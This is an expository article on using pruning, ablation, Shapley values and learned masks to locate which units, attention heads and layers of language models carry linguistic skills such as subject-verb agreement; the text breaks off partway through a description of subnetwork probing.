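# Pruning and ablation as evidence of which parts of a language model implement which linguistic skills

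## How removing parts of a network can show what they do

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, most often to the next word given the words before it. Such models write grammatical sentences although nobody programmed grammar rules into them. One way to find out which parts of a trained network implement a linguistic skill is to remove parts. In an ablation, the experimenter overwrites the output of one or a few parts with a value that carries no information about the task, and checks which skills fail. Pruning removes many parts at once, usually with a mask of zeros and ones that marks which parts stay, to test what the remaining network can still do. Neuroscientists reason similarly from brain lesions, as Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024).

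*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on what language models know about syntax and found that only 19% of studies intervened on the model, for example by removing parts of it. Many of the others trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to recover a property such as part of speech from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Removing parts of the model tests more directly whether it does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with grammar tests on 32 models and found that success at probing for syntax did not explain success on the tests.

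### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Millière and Buckner describe this as a set of parallel streams, one at each token position, which researchers call residual streams. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

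A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a head can bring the plural number of "keys" to the position where the model must predict a verb. The neurons of the MLP work within one position. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the stream at that position and adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by that activation. Weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what every head and neuron computes. An experimenter can remove components of any size, including weights, neurons, heads and layers. The word "unit" is narrower and means one coordinate of the internal activations, such as a neuron.

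Even a small model has many components. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used the open research model Pythia-1b to trace subject-verb agreement, the rule that a verb matches its subject in number. The model has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), so an experimenter can easily delete or replace one term and leave the others alone. Later components still respond to the change, which complicates the interpretation of almost every result.

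Older studies often used other designs. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that fills in hidden words using the context on both sides. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and passes a single running state from each token to the next. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of this state it keeps, overwrites and passes on.

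### Measuring a linguistic skill

Researchers need a score for a skill to tell when it fails. Most scores use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. Usually one sentence is grammatical and the other is not, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. For a model that predicts the next token, the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For BERT and similar models, researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens.

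The standard English collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena that include subject-verb agreement, pronoun binding, and the licensing of words like "ever" by a negation. A script fills templates from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, so that both sentences in a pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Guessing yields 50%. In 2019, GPT-2 scored 81.5% and individual people scored 88.6%. By the time of the review by Graichen and colleagues, the best transformer matched or passed people in 7 of 11 categories.

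*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why tests of grammar need pairs of sentences. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on its grammar. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", since texts seldom mention several moons. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the small probability of an error in expressing it, and K the number of errors a writer could make at that point. On the paper's assumptions, the correct sentence has a probability of roughly P(m)(1 − ε), and a version with one particular error roughly P(m)(1 − ε)ε/K. The ratio of the two is K/ε, which concerns grammar and no longer includes P(m). P(m) cancels only to the extent that both sentences suggest the same message.

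BLiMP covers only what its templates can express. Its ellipsis sets, for instance, contain only special cases in which both sentences can have the same length. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the templates for low structural diversity and implausible sentences. Warstadt and colleagues had conceded the implausibility but argued that the comparison remains valid because both sentences in a pair are equally affected. That argument does not address the low diversity. Accuracy is also a limited measure for removal experiments because it records only which sentence the model prefers. If an ablation cuts the model's preference for the right sentence from 20:1 to 2:1, accuracy does not change.

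The log-probability gap captures such partial damage. After "The key to the cabinet", it is the log-probability of "is" minus the log-probability of "are". With natural logarithms, a gap of 3 means the model gives "is" about twenty times the probability of "are". A model that gives "is" the higher probability after every subject also has a positive gap here, even though it doesn't track the subject. Yao and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct only if the model also gives "are" the higher probability after "The keys to the cabinet". The gap compares only two words at one position, so it cannot show whether an ablation has damaged anything else.

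For general damage, researchers turn to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text. For N words it is

p(w₁, w₂, …, w_N)^(−1/N),

the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each word in turn. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 20 words. As *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) points out, a sentence can be perfectly grammatical and still have a vanishingly low probability. Agreement also decides only a small share of the words in a text, so a model might lose it with little effect on the average. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021), models with the same training data reached very similar perplexities and differed dramatically on tests of syntax. A jump in perplexity after an ablation is a sign of harm, but it does not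 identify the skill.

### From compression to explanation

Pruning is almost three decades older than the transformer, and two of its inventors, Mozer and Smolensky, already hoped to use it to understand networks as well as shrink them. Their late-1980s paper *Skeletonization* defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. In one demonstration, they trained a tiny network on four inputs whose correlations with the right answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so the first input alone was enough for perfect answers. The strengths of the trained connections still reflected the correlations in the training data, averaging 3.15 for the first input and 1.23 for the second. Removing inputs showed that the network needed only the first, since the relevance of the others was negligible.

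Pruning was long used mainly for compression. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla pruned a handwritten-digit recognition network to make it smaller, faster and better at generalising. They deleted about 60% of its parameters and, after retraining, saw almost no change in performance. Such results showed that trained networks contain many expendable parameters, and raised the question of what distinguishes the ones that remain.

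Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied that surviving part, the subnetwork. They hypothesized that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can train alone from the same starting weights and match the full network's accuracy in at most as many steps. To find such a "winning ticket", they trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again, usually over several rounds. In small image classifiers, the winning tickets had 10–20% of the original weights or fewer. The subnetworks performed far worse when they kept the same connections but started from new random weights, so the pattern of connections could not alone explain the success. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that later work has supported the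 hypothesis, but that the field still has no agreed experimental setting.

In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) used pruning to test whether a language model must pick up linguistic structure to predict words well, or whether that structure sits in surplus weights that pruning would discard. They pruned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and two older models that produce word vectors. All three could lose up to 60% of their weights without much harm to prediction. In most cases, probe scores for linguistic structure fell as prediction got worse, so the structure was evidently not confined to surplus weights. Part-of-speech information was more robust than phrase structure.

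This still does not show which parts of a network implement a skill. Researchers retrain a winning ticket after pruning, so it may come to work differently from the original network. The masks of Nikoulina and colleagues also served word prediction in general and could not separate one skill from another. To locate a skill, an experimenter has to keep the trained weights and choose the mask for that skill. Hanna and colleagues describe how researchers developed masks for efficiency and have since used them to find modules, including subnetworks for particular languages.

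### Removing a part and removing everything else

An experimenter can test a component by removing it or by removing everything else, and the two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose that two attention heads each pass on the number of the subject, and either is enough alone. Removing just one of them then changes nothing. Conversely, removing the layer that first recognises words would disrupt agreement along with everything else, but that layer could not produce a verb by itself.

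Yao and colleagues measure the effect of removing a component by its necessity:

necessity = (original gap − gap after ablation) ÷ original gap

A value of 0 means that the ablation had no effect, and a value of 1 that it abolished the preference for the right verb. For sufficiency they leave the component in place but swap its activation for the one it has on the partner sentence, here "The keys to the cabinet":

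sufficiency = (original gap − gap after swap) ÷ (original gap − partner's gap)

The partner's gap is also the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", so it should be negative. A sufficiency of 1 means swapping this one activation had the same effect as swapping the subject itself.

In an invented example, the gap is 3 on the original sentence and −3 on its partner. Ablating one head reduces the gap on the original sentence to 0.6, so the head's necessity is (3 − 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.8. Swapping in the head's activation from the partner sentence instead reduces the gap to −1.2, so its sufficiency is (3 + 1.2) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.7, which means the swap moved the model 70% of the way to the opposite verb. Neither number is a share of the skill. For example, two heads that depend on each other can both have a necessity of 0.8, which adds up to more than 1.

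The opposite experiment usually concerns a circuit, a small set of components, often with the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for one task. The experimenter ablates the circuit's complement, which is everything outside it, and measures how much of the performance survives. Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness as

faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) ÷ (full model's score − corrupted score)

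where the corrupted score is what the model achieves when all of it runs on the partner sentence. To continue the invented example, if a circuit around the head keeps a gap of 2.1 while the rest of the network carries values from the partner, its faithfulness is (2.1 + 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues accept circuits at 0.85 or above, because the last few points would require a long tail of minor connections. A value above 1 is possible. It means that the circuit omits components that work against the task.

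Researchers use "sufficient" for both the swap test and the isolation test. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it performs the task while everything outside it is ablated. Yao and colleagues call a component sufficient if its swapped activation steers the output, with the whole network still running to turn that activation into a verb. A single head can do well on the swap test and produce nothing in isolation. Yao and colleagues chose the swap partly because a single component's complement is hard to define. It is not obvious how much of the network should count as the head's surroundings and how much as its competitors.

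If the faithfulness and swap-sufficiency tests use the same score and take every replacement value from the partner sentence, a circuit's faithfulness equals 1 minus the swap-sufficiency of its complement (the rest of the network), because both tests then make the same replacements in the complement. High faithfulness therefore means that swapping the complement all at once has little effect on the output.

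### What to put in the gap

When researchers ablate a component, they replace its activation with one of three values. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Counterfactual ablation, which many authors call activation patching, uses the activation from a contrasting input, as in the swap test. As Millière and Buckner describe it, researchers run the model on one input and store its activations, run it on a second input, then run the second input again with one activation replaced by its stored value from the first.

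The three choices remove different things. Zero ablation removes everything the component contributes, including any constant amount that later layers rely on. Mozer and Smolensky observed that a fixed number could replace a unit whose activity is nearly constant. Mean ablation applies this observation by keeping the constant amount and removing whatever varies from sentence to sentence. Counterfactual ablation is narrower and changes only what distinguishes the two inputs, which in a good minimal pair is whether the subject is singular or plural.

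According to Hanna and colleagues, zero ablation is also risky because activations are seldom zero in normal operation. The later layers then receive input unlike any in training, so performance may drop even if the component had no role in the task. Replacing activations with their averages is less disruptive but can cause the same problem. Counterfactual values avoid it because the component does produce them on real sentences. Hanna and colleagues knew of no equivalent for individual weights, so studies that prune weights generally set them to zero and have the same problem. Ablation can also make a component seem less important than it is, because other components may change their contributions and partly restore the behaviour, an effect called self-repair.

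### Controls

Damage almost anywhere in a network has some effect, so a result needs a comparison. One option is a random control, in which the experimenter ablates or keeps an equal number of randomly chosen components. In a task where two of seven inputs were enough, Mozer and Smolensky's procedure found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would be expected to find one in 9.5% of runs. Le Cun and colleagues found random deletion so harmful that they could not draw its curve on the same scale. A fair random control should match more than the number of components. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing such neurons imprecisely can ruin a model, as Hanna and colleagues report from earlier work, so a set that includes them will look important for any task.

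A complement control removes the subnetwork thought to carry a skill and tests whether the rest of the network still has that skill. If the rest still handles agreement, for example, the subnetwork may be sufficient for agreement without being necessary.

The remaining problem is selectivity, for which the standard comes from neuropsychology. A patient who has lost skill X but kept skill Y shows a single dissociation. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because X may be more fragile, so that any injury would affect it first. A double dissociation adds a second patient, with a different injury, who has lost Y but kept X. A difference in fragility cannot explain both cases. In a network, a double dissociation requires one set of components whose removal harms agreement but spares, say, pronoun binding, and another set whose removal has the reverse effect. Even this supports only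 a relative separation, since a skill can depend on many components that neither ablation removed.

### Estimating removals from gradients

Measuring each removal separately is expensive. A necessity score for each MLP neuron of Pythia-1b would take 131,072 ablations, each of them repeated over a whole set of sentences, and connections between components are more numerous still. Most large studies therefore estimate the effects from gradients. The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to an activation: it gives the change in the score per unit of change in the activation, for very small changes. A first-order Taylor estimate extends that slope in a straight line to the full size of the removal:

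change in score ≈ (replacement value − current activation) × gradient

If the head's activation in the invented example is treated as one number that lies 2 above its average, and the slope of the gap is 1.1, the estimated drop under mean ablation is 2.2, compared with a measured drop of 2.4. Estimating drops this way takes much less computation than measuring them, because one backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the slopes for all components at once. Hanna and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass per example to cover every connection in a model, whereas direct measurement would need a separate forward pass for each connection.

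The idea goes back to the first pruning papers. Mozer and Smolensky attached an imaginary gate to each unit and used the slope of the error with respect to the gate to estimate the effect of removing the unit. Le Cun and colleagues used the second-order term instead, because the slope is zero once training has fully converged. They estimated the effect of deleting a weight u as hu²/2, where h is the curvature of the error with respect to u. Their predictions matched the true error until they had deleted about 30% of the parameters, then became less accurate, partly because the method adds up the effects of individual deletions and ignores interactions between them.

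The reported accuracy of first-order estimates varies with the network. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) scored each weight by multiplying its value by its gradient and squaring the result. In large image classifiers, these scores had a correlation above 93% with measured importance. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) compared first- and second-order estimates with the effects of actually removing neurons from small networks. It found that both ranked neurons inconsistently and that first-order estimates were worse. The paper on the pruning method *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) keeps the first-order estimate as a practical default but acknowledges that second-order versions sometimes give better results.

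A straight-line estimate is inaccurate where the true curve bends, for example when a neuron is near the limit of its range and a small change has no effect but a large one would. Hanna and colleagues reduce the error by computing the gradient at several points between the original and the replacement input. They still consider the estimates better for ranking connections than for measuring the size of each effect, but a ranking is enough to find candidates. Yao and colleagues treat their gradient scores as hypotheses about which neurons matter, then ablate and swap the top-ranked neurons to measure the effect directly.

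## Removing one unit, head or layer at a time

In the simplest removal experiment, researchers ablate one component, test the network, restore the component and repeat with the next. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) did this with every unit of a recurrent network and provided the first strong evidence that a language model stores a grammatical feature in single units.

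### Number units in an English LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues tested an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, trained on English Wikipedia. They generated 600 sentences for each condition of several sentence patterns and counted how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. In the most useful pattern, a second noun stands between the subject and the verb, as in "The boy near the cars greets the guy". When the two nouns differ in number, a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will prefer the wrong verb form.

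They then set the activation of each unit to zero in turn. Only two of the 1,300 ablations consistently brought accuracy to around chance, which is 50%, on the sentences with conflicting nouns:

| Subject and second noun | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, then singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | drop under 10 points |
| Singular, then plural | 87.2% | drop under 10 points | 54.2% |

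This is a double dissociation between plural and singular subjects, but detecting it depended on the choice of test sentences. On a set of natural sentences from a corpus, removing the plural unit (776) cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit (988) had no comparable effect.

To find out how the two units work, Lakretz and colleagues recorded their gates. Each LSTM unit holds a memory value C, which it updates at every word t:

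C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × C̃(t)

Here C̃ is the candidate new value. The forget gate f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate to add. At a singular subject, the singular unit's forget gate drops, clearing the old value, and its input gate opens, storing the new one. The input gate then closes and the forget gate rises towards 1, so the second noun cannot overwrite the stored number. Just before the verb, a third gate releases the value, and the unit's outgoing weights favour singular verb forms. The plural unit does the same for plural subjects.

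The gates must also keep their settings until the verb. The researchers looked for units that might control them by training a regression model to predict, from the network's activity, how many phrases were still open at each word. Unit 1150 had one of the highest weights in that model. Its activity rises from the subject to the verb, even if another subject and verb come in between, and drops sharply afterwards. It has exceptionally positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative connections to their input gates, so the number units keep what they have stored while unit 1150 is active.

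The evidence that unit 1150 plays this controlling role comes from its activity and connections. It did not stand out when the researchers ablated units one at a time. When they ablated all the syntax-tracking units together, accuracy on most of the tests with a distracting noun fell significantly further than it did with 1,000 random groups of the same size.

### Number and gender in Italian

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment in Italian, where adjectives also agree with nouns in gender. Ablating unit 815, the most influential unit in an LSTM of the same design, cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.75 for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 0.98 to 0.95 for the reverse. The researchers trained 19 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights.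 Ablating a single unit did not reduce number agreement to chance in any of the 20 networks.

They therefore ranked the units by their individual effects and removed the top one, then the top two, and so on up to the top ten. For plural subjects, average accuracy reached chance, about 0.5, after two units were removed and eventually fell to about 0.1. It fell below chance because the networks chose the singular verb almost every time, rather than guessing once they had lost the subject's number. The singular was their default, so they needed stored information about number mainly to override it.

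The default to the singular probably also explains why removing unit 815 did so little harm to verb agreement with singular subjects. The unit's activity is negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, so it encodes both numbers. But a network that no longer encodes a singular subject's number still gets the verb right if it defaults to the singular. A small drop in accuracy after an ablation therefore does not show that the unit carried no information about the feature.

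For gender, the test sentences resembled "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), in which the adjective must be masculine. Removing three of the 1,300 units brought average accuracy across the 20 networks near chance, to 0.56 for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 0.52 for the reverse. The networks had no default gender comparable to the default singular.

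If so few units carry number over long distances, a network should struggle to carry two numbers at once. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues tested this on sentences like "Il figlio che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama evita" ("The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids"). When the two subjects differed in number, the network usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, so it did worse than chance on that verb, but it did better than chance on the outer verb. The 61 Italian speakers who took a similar test also made more errors on the inner verb, but stayed above chance. The network's failure appeared with no units removed, so it cannot be a side effect of zero ablation.

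The researchers suggest that LSTMs may concentrate such features in a few units because each gate acts directly on a single unit's memory. Transformers have no such gates, and later researchers studying how they handle agreement have mostly looked for circuits.

### Pruning attention heads

In 2019, two groups removed attention heads from transformers, mostly translation models. The translation models have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Both groups measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine translation and a human one from 0 to 100.

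Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the output of one head at a time to zero in an English–French model that scored 36.05 BLEU. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder made a statistically significant difference, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. The researchers concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". They also reduced each layer in turn to its single best head. This did little harm in most layers of the translation model, or in any layer of a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The major exception was the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder, where the score fell by over 13 BLEU.

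Although most heads could be removed individually with little harm, Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20% of heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply. They removed heads cumulatively from across the whole network, ordering them either by the measured effect of removing each head alone or by a gradient estimate. The gradient order worked better, so even exact measurements of individual removals were not the best guide to which heads could be removed together.

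*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) describes three roles of the important heads in encoders with 48 heads. A positional head gives its largest attention weight to the word immediately before or after the current one at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head connects words in a particular grammatical relation more often than a rule based on typical distance would. In an English–Russian model trained on film subtitles, for example, the best head connected verbs to their subjects 77% of the time, compared with 45% for the distance rule. In the third role, one head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

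To prune the encoder, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. On news and similar text, the English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU after pruning removed 38 of its 48 heads. The subtitle model lost 0.25 BLEU with only four heads left. Pruning removed the specialised heads last, and with 17 heads left the subtitle model still had heads performing all three roles.

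However, the encoder's other weights also changed during this pruning. With fewer heads left, some positional heads began to track syntactic relations too. The surviving heads therefore show how few heads an encoder needs after adjusting, but they may have had different roles in the original network. The adjustment seems to matter a great deal. When Michel and colleagues kept 20% of the encoder's self-attention heads without retraining, their model's score fell by about 6 points, to around 30 BLEU. Voita and colleagues kept a similar share and lost 0.15 BLEU, though with a different model and language pair.

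Neither study scored grammatical skills separately. A head that matters only for an uncommon construction could have looked expendable in both.

### Shapley values for heads

Removing one head at a time underestimates the importance of heads that can substitute for each other. One remedy is the Shapley value, which takes into account each head's effect in many partly pruned networks, including some where its substitute has already been removed. The method comes from game theory, where it is used to divide the proceeds of a joint project among the participants.

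Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, applied it to attention heads. They start with the full network, remove the heads in a random order, and record how much the score falls at each step. A head's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

Shapley value of head h = average of (score just before removing h − score just after)

In an invented example, a network has two heads that do nearly the same job. It scores 3.0 with both heads, 2.8 with either one alone and 0.1 with neither. Removing one head from the full network lowers the score by only 0.2, but then removing the other lowers it by 2.7. A head's Shapley value is the average drop from removing it across the two possible removal orders, which is (0.2 + 2.7) ÷ 2 = 1.45. The two heads' values add up to 2.9, the full difference between having both heads and having neither.

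A Shapley value does not reveal whether heads are redundant. Three very different pairs all receive 1.45 per head:

| How the heads work | Both | Either one | Neither | Cost of removing one | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is almost enough | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.45 |
| Each adds its own share | 3.0 | 1.55 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Neither works alone | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 1.45 |

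The cost of a single removal separates the three cases, so the two measures are most informative together.

Computing exact values is infeasible for real models. BERT has 144 heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Held and Yang therefore sample random orders. To save more computation, they stop sampling a head once they are reasonably confident that it is not harmful, and they abandon each order when fewer than half of the heads remain.

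The second shortcut brings the values back toward those from single removals. Suppose the model has the two redundant heads and 142 others that have no effect on the score. With complete orders, each redundant head still has a value of 1.45. If sampling stops halfway through each order, the other redundant head has already been removed in only about a quarter of the recorded removals, and the average falls to about 0.8.

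Shapley values can also be negative, which indicates that a head hurts performance. Held and Yang looked for such heads in XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. In a test of inference between sentences, one head helped with Swahili but hurt performance in the other 14 languages. In part-of-speech tagging, removing the 18 heads with reliably negative values for Chinese raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing the same number of heads at random raised it to 55.3%.

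### Heads for different grammatical phenomena

In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) used Shapley values to test whether related grammatical phenomena depend on the same heads. They trained small add-on modules for BERT and RoBERTa, along with a classifier that judges which of two sentences is grammatical. For each of the 67 BLiMP sets, they calculated the Shapley values of all 144 heads, then grouped the sets into ten clusters by the similarity of these values.

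Six clusters largely matched between the two models. One consisted mainly of sets on negative polarity items such as "ever". Another covered the binding of pronouns like "himself", and a third covered filler-gap dependencies, in which a word like "who" appears far from where it would normally occur. Some clusters crossed BLiMP's categories in ways that make linguistic sense. In RoBERTa, for instance, determiner-noun agreement ("this sketch") clustered with several sets on subject-verb agreement, which also concerns number.

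BERT's clusters were less clear. One contained 25 of the 67 sets, from nine categories. The clustering algorithm has a random element, and when Fekete and Bjerva reran it on BERT's values, the new clusters matched the originals with an average purity of 0.50. A perfect match would score 1, and random clusters scored 0.28. RoBERTa's average purity was 0.77.

To test the clusters, they removed the ten heads with the highest values for one BLiMP set and measured BERT's accuracy on all the others. If the sets in a cluster rely on the same heads, accuracy should fall more inside the cluster than outside it. It fell significantly more inside for three of the six matching clusters (negative polarity, binding and filler-gap dependencies), but for only two of 125 random clusters.

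The other three clusters showed no significant difference. Two of them, on quantifiers and on the choice between "who" and "that", contained just two sets each, too few for a useful test. The third covered island effects, which are limits on where a question word can come from, such as the one that makes "What had Russell attacked and Douglas?" ungrammatical. Fekete and Bjerva suggest that knowledge of these limits may be spread over more than ten heads.

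The within-cluster figures seem to include each set tested without its own top ten heads, since a cluster of two sets yielded four measurements. That would make every cluster look somewhat more cohesive than it is. The add-on modules were trained on 800 pairs from every BLiMP set, so the values describe the adapted model rather than the original, though Fekete and Bjerva expect such modules mainly to bring out knowledge the model already has. They also acknowledge the usual risk of zero ablation.

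### Removing a whole layer

A larger component is less likely to have a substitute, but removing it gives less evidence about which part of it was responsible. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, removed one layer at a time from six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, passing the residual stream straight from the layer before to the layer after. They measured the share of sentences for which the model still predicted the same next token.

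One study compared sentences that differ only in their conjunctions. "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" coordinates two clauses, while "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting" places one inside the other. The actual test sentences had four clauses each. Removing a layer tended to change the model's prediction more often for the subordinated sentences, especially in the earlier layers.

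In four of the six models, accuracy also dropped clearly when the removed layer was one of the middle layers where the activations had their highest intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the activations vary, and earlier work had linked its peak to deeper linguistic processing. In Qwen, accuracy on subordinated sentences dropped when the removed layer came just after the peak. In Gemma, removing a layer late in the peak lowered accuracy more on coordinated sentences than on subordinated ones.

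Two other contrasts showed no difference under layer removal:

- **Position of the relative clause:** "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", because a clause separates subject and verb.
- **Ambiguity:** In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either person could have given birth. Replacing "friend" with "boy" removes the ambiguity.

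For both contrasts, only removing the first or last layers had a strong effect, and that effect was similar for the harder and easier sentences. Yet the harder sentences were less predictable to the intact models, and the intrinsic dimension of the models' activations also differed between the two versions. The models evidently processed the two versions differently in ways that removing a layer did not reveal.

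The score measures change rather than error because, as Baroni and colleagues point out, the original prediction may be no better than the new one. A prediction may also change easily because two tokens were nearly tied. For the comparison of coordination and subordination, the researchers addressed this by measuring how far the whole probability distribution shifted, and found a similar pattern. The experiment locates layers that matter more for processing nested sentences, but it does not test whether the models lose any particular grammatical ability.

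### When components share a job

A large, selective drop in performance after a single removal is good evidence that the network relies on that component for the sentences tested, as long as the replacement value does not cause the damage. A small drop may mean that the network does not use the component, that a default happens to give the right answer, that another component does the same job, or that self-repair hides the loss.

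Removing components in groups can reveal functions that they share, but there are too many groups to test them all. The LSTMs' 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and over 365 million triples. The Italian study avoided testing every group by choosing the units with the largest individual effects. This works when removing each unit alone does some damage, but two units that can fully substitute for each other would both rank near the bottom and never be removed together.

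The English LSTM had such a hidden group. Removing any single unit did little harm to accuracy on simple sentences like "The boy greets the guy", although the network needed the subject's number to choose the verb. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier on the network's activity to find where this information was stored. They found ten more units that encode the number of the most recent noun and have outgoing weights that separate singular from plural verbs. These units are enough when the subject and verb are close, but they don't help when a distracting noun comes between them. Removing all ten together reduced accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

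## Learning a mask that keeps one linguistic skill

A network has too many groups of components to test by removing each one in turn, but gradient descent can search for a useful group. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, attached an adjustable gate to each neuron of BERT and trained the gates to keep only what one linguistic task needs. This method, called subnetwork probing, sets some of the model's weights to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

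### Why not train a classifier?

Cao and colleagues wanted an alternative to probing with a small classifier, because a probe that scores well may have learned the task from its own training examples instead of finding the information in the network.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much probes can learn by themselves. They gave every word a random tag from a set of 45, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag. The network was ELMo, an LSTM language model. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real part-of-speech tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's scores on real and random tags selectivity, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for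 probes.

A mask should have less room to memorise. It adds no new computation to the network and can only delete what is there.

### Training the gates

A gate that must be either 0 or 1 is hard to train because gradient descent changes values in small steps. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) solved this problem for network compression in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* by making each gate random and training the probability that it is open.

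Each gate has one adjustable number, θ. To set the gate, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log(u ÷ (1 − u)) + θ) ÷ β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how closely s bunches around the two ends. The second line stretches the range so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1, then cuts off whatever lies below 0 or above 1. The gate's value z is therefore often exactly 0 or exactly 1. When it falls in between, a small change in θ changes z a little, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. Louizos and colleagues call this the hard concrete distribution. For β = 0.5, it gives these probabilities:

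| θ | Gate exactly 0 | In between | Gate exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| 0 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 86% |

Gates that do no harm would stay open if open gates were free, so the method adds a sparsity penalty, which is the average probability that a gate is not zero:

penalty = average over all gates of σ(θ + β log 11)

The 11 is 1.1 ÷ 0.1, from the two ends of the stretched range. The penalty counts open gates, so keeping a large weight adds no more to it than keeping a small one.

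Louizos and colleagues trained the gates and the weights together. Cao and colleagues froze the weights, which turns a compression method into a way of examining a finished model:

1. Freeze BERT's weights, attach a gate to each neuron, and add a small output layer, the head, that converts BERT's final activations into labels.
2. Draw a value for every gate and multiply the weights behind the gate by it.
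3. Run the masked model on labelled sentences and add λ times the penalty to its error, where λ sets the price of an open gate.
4. Adjust each θ, and the weights of the head, by gradient descent. Repeat from step 2 with new random draws.
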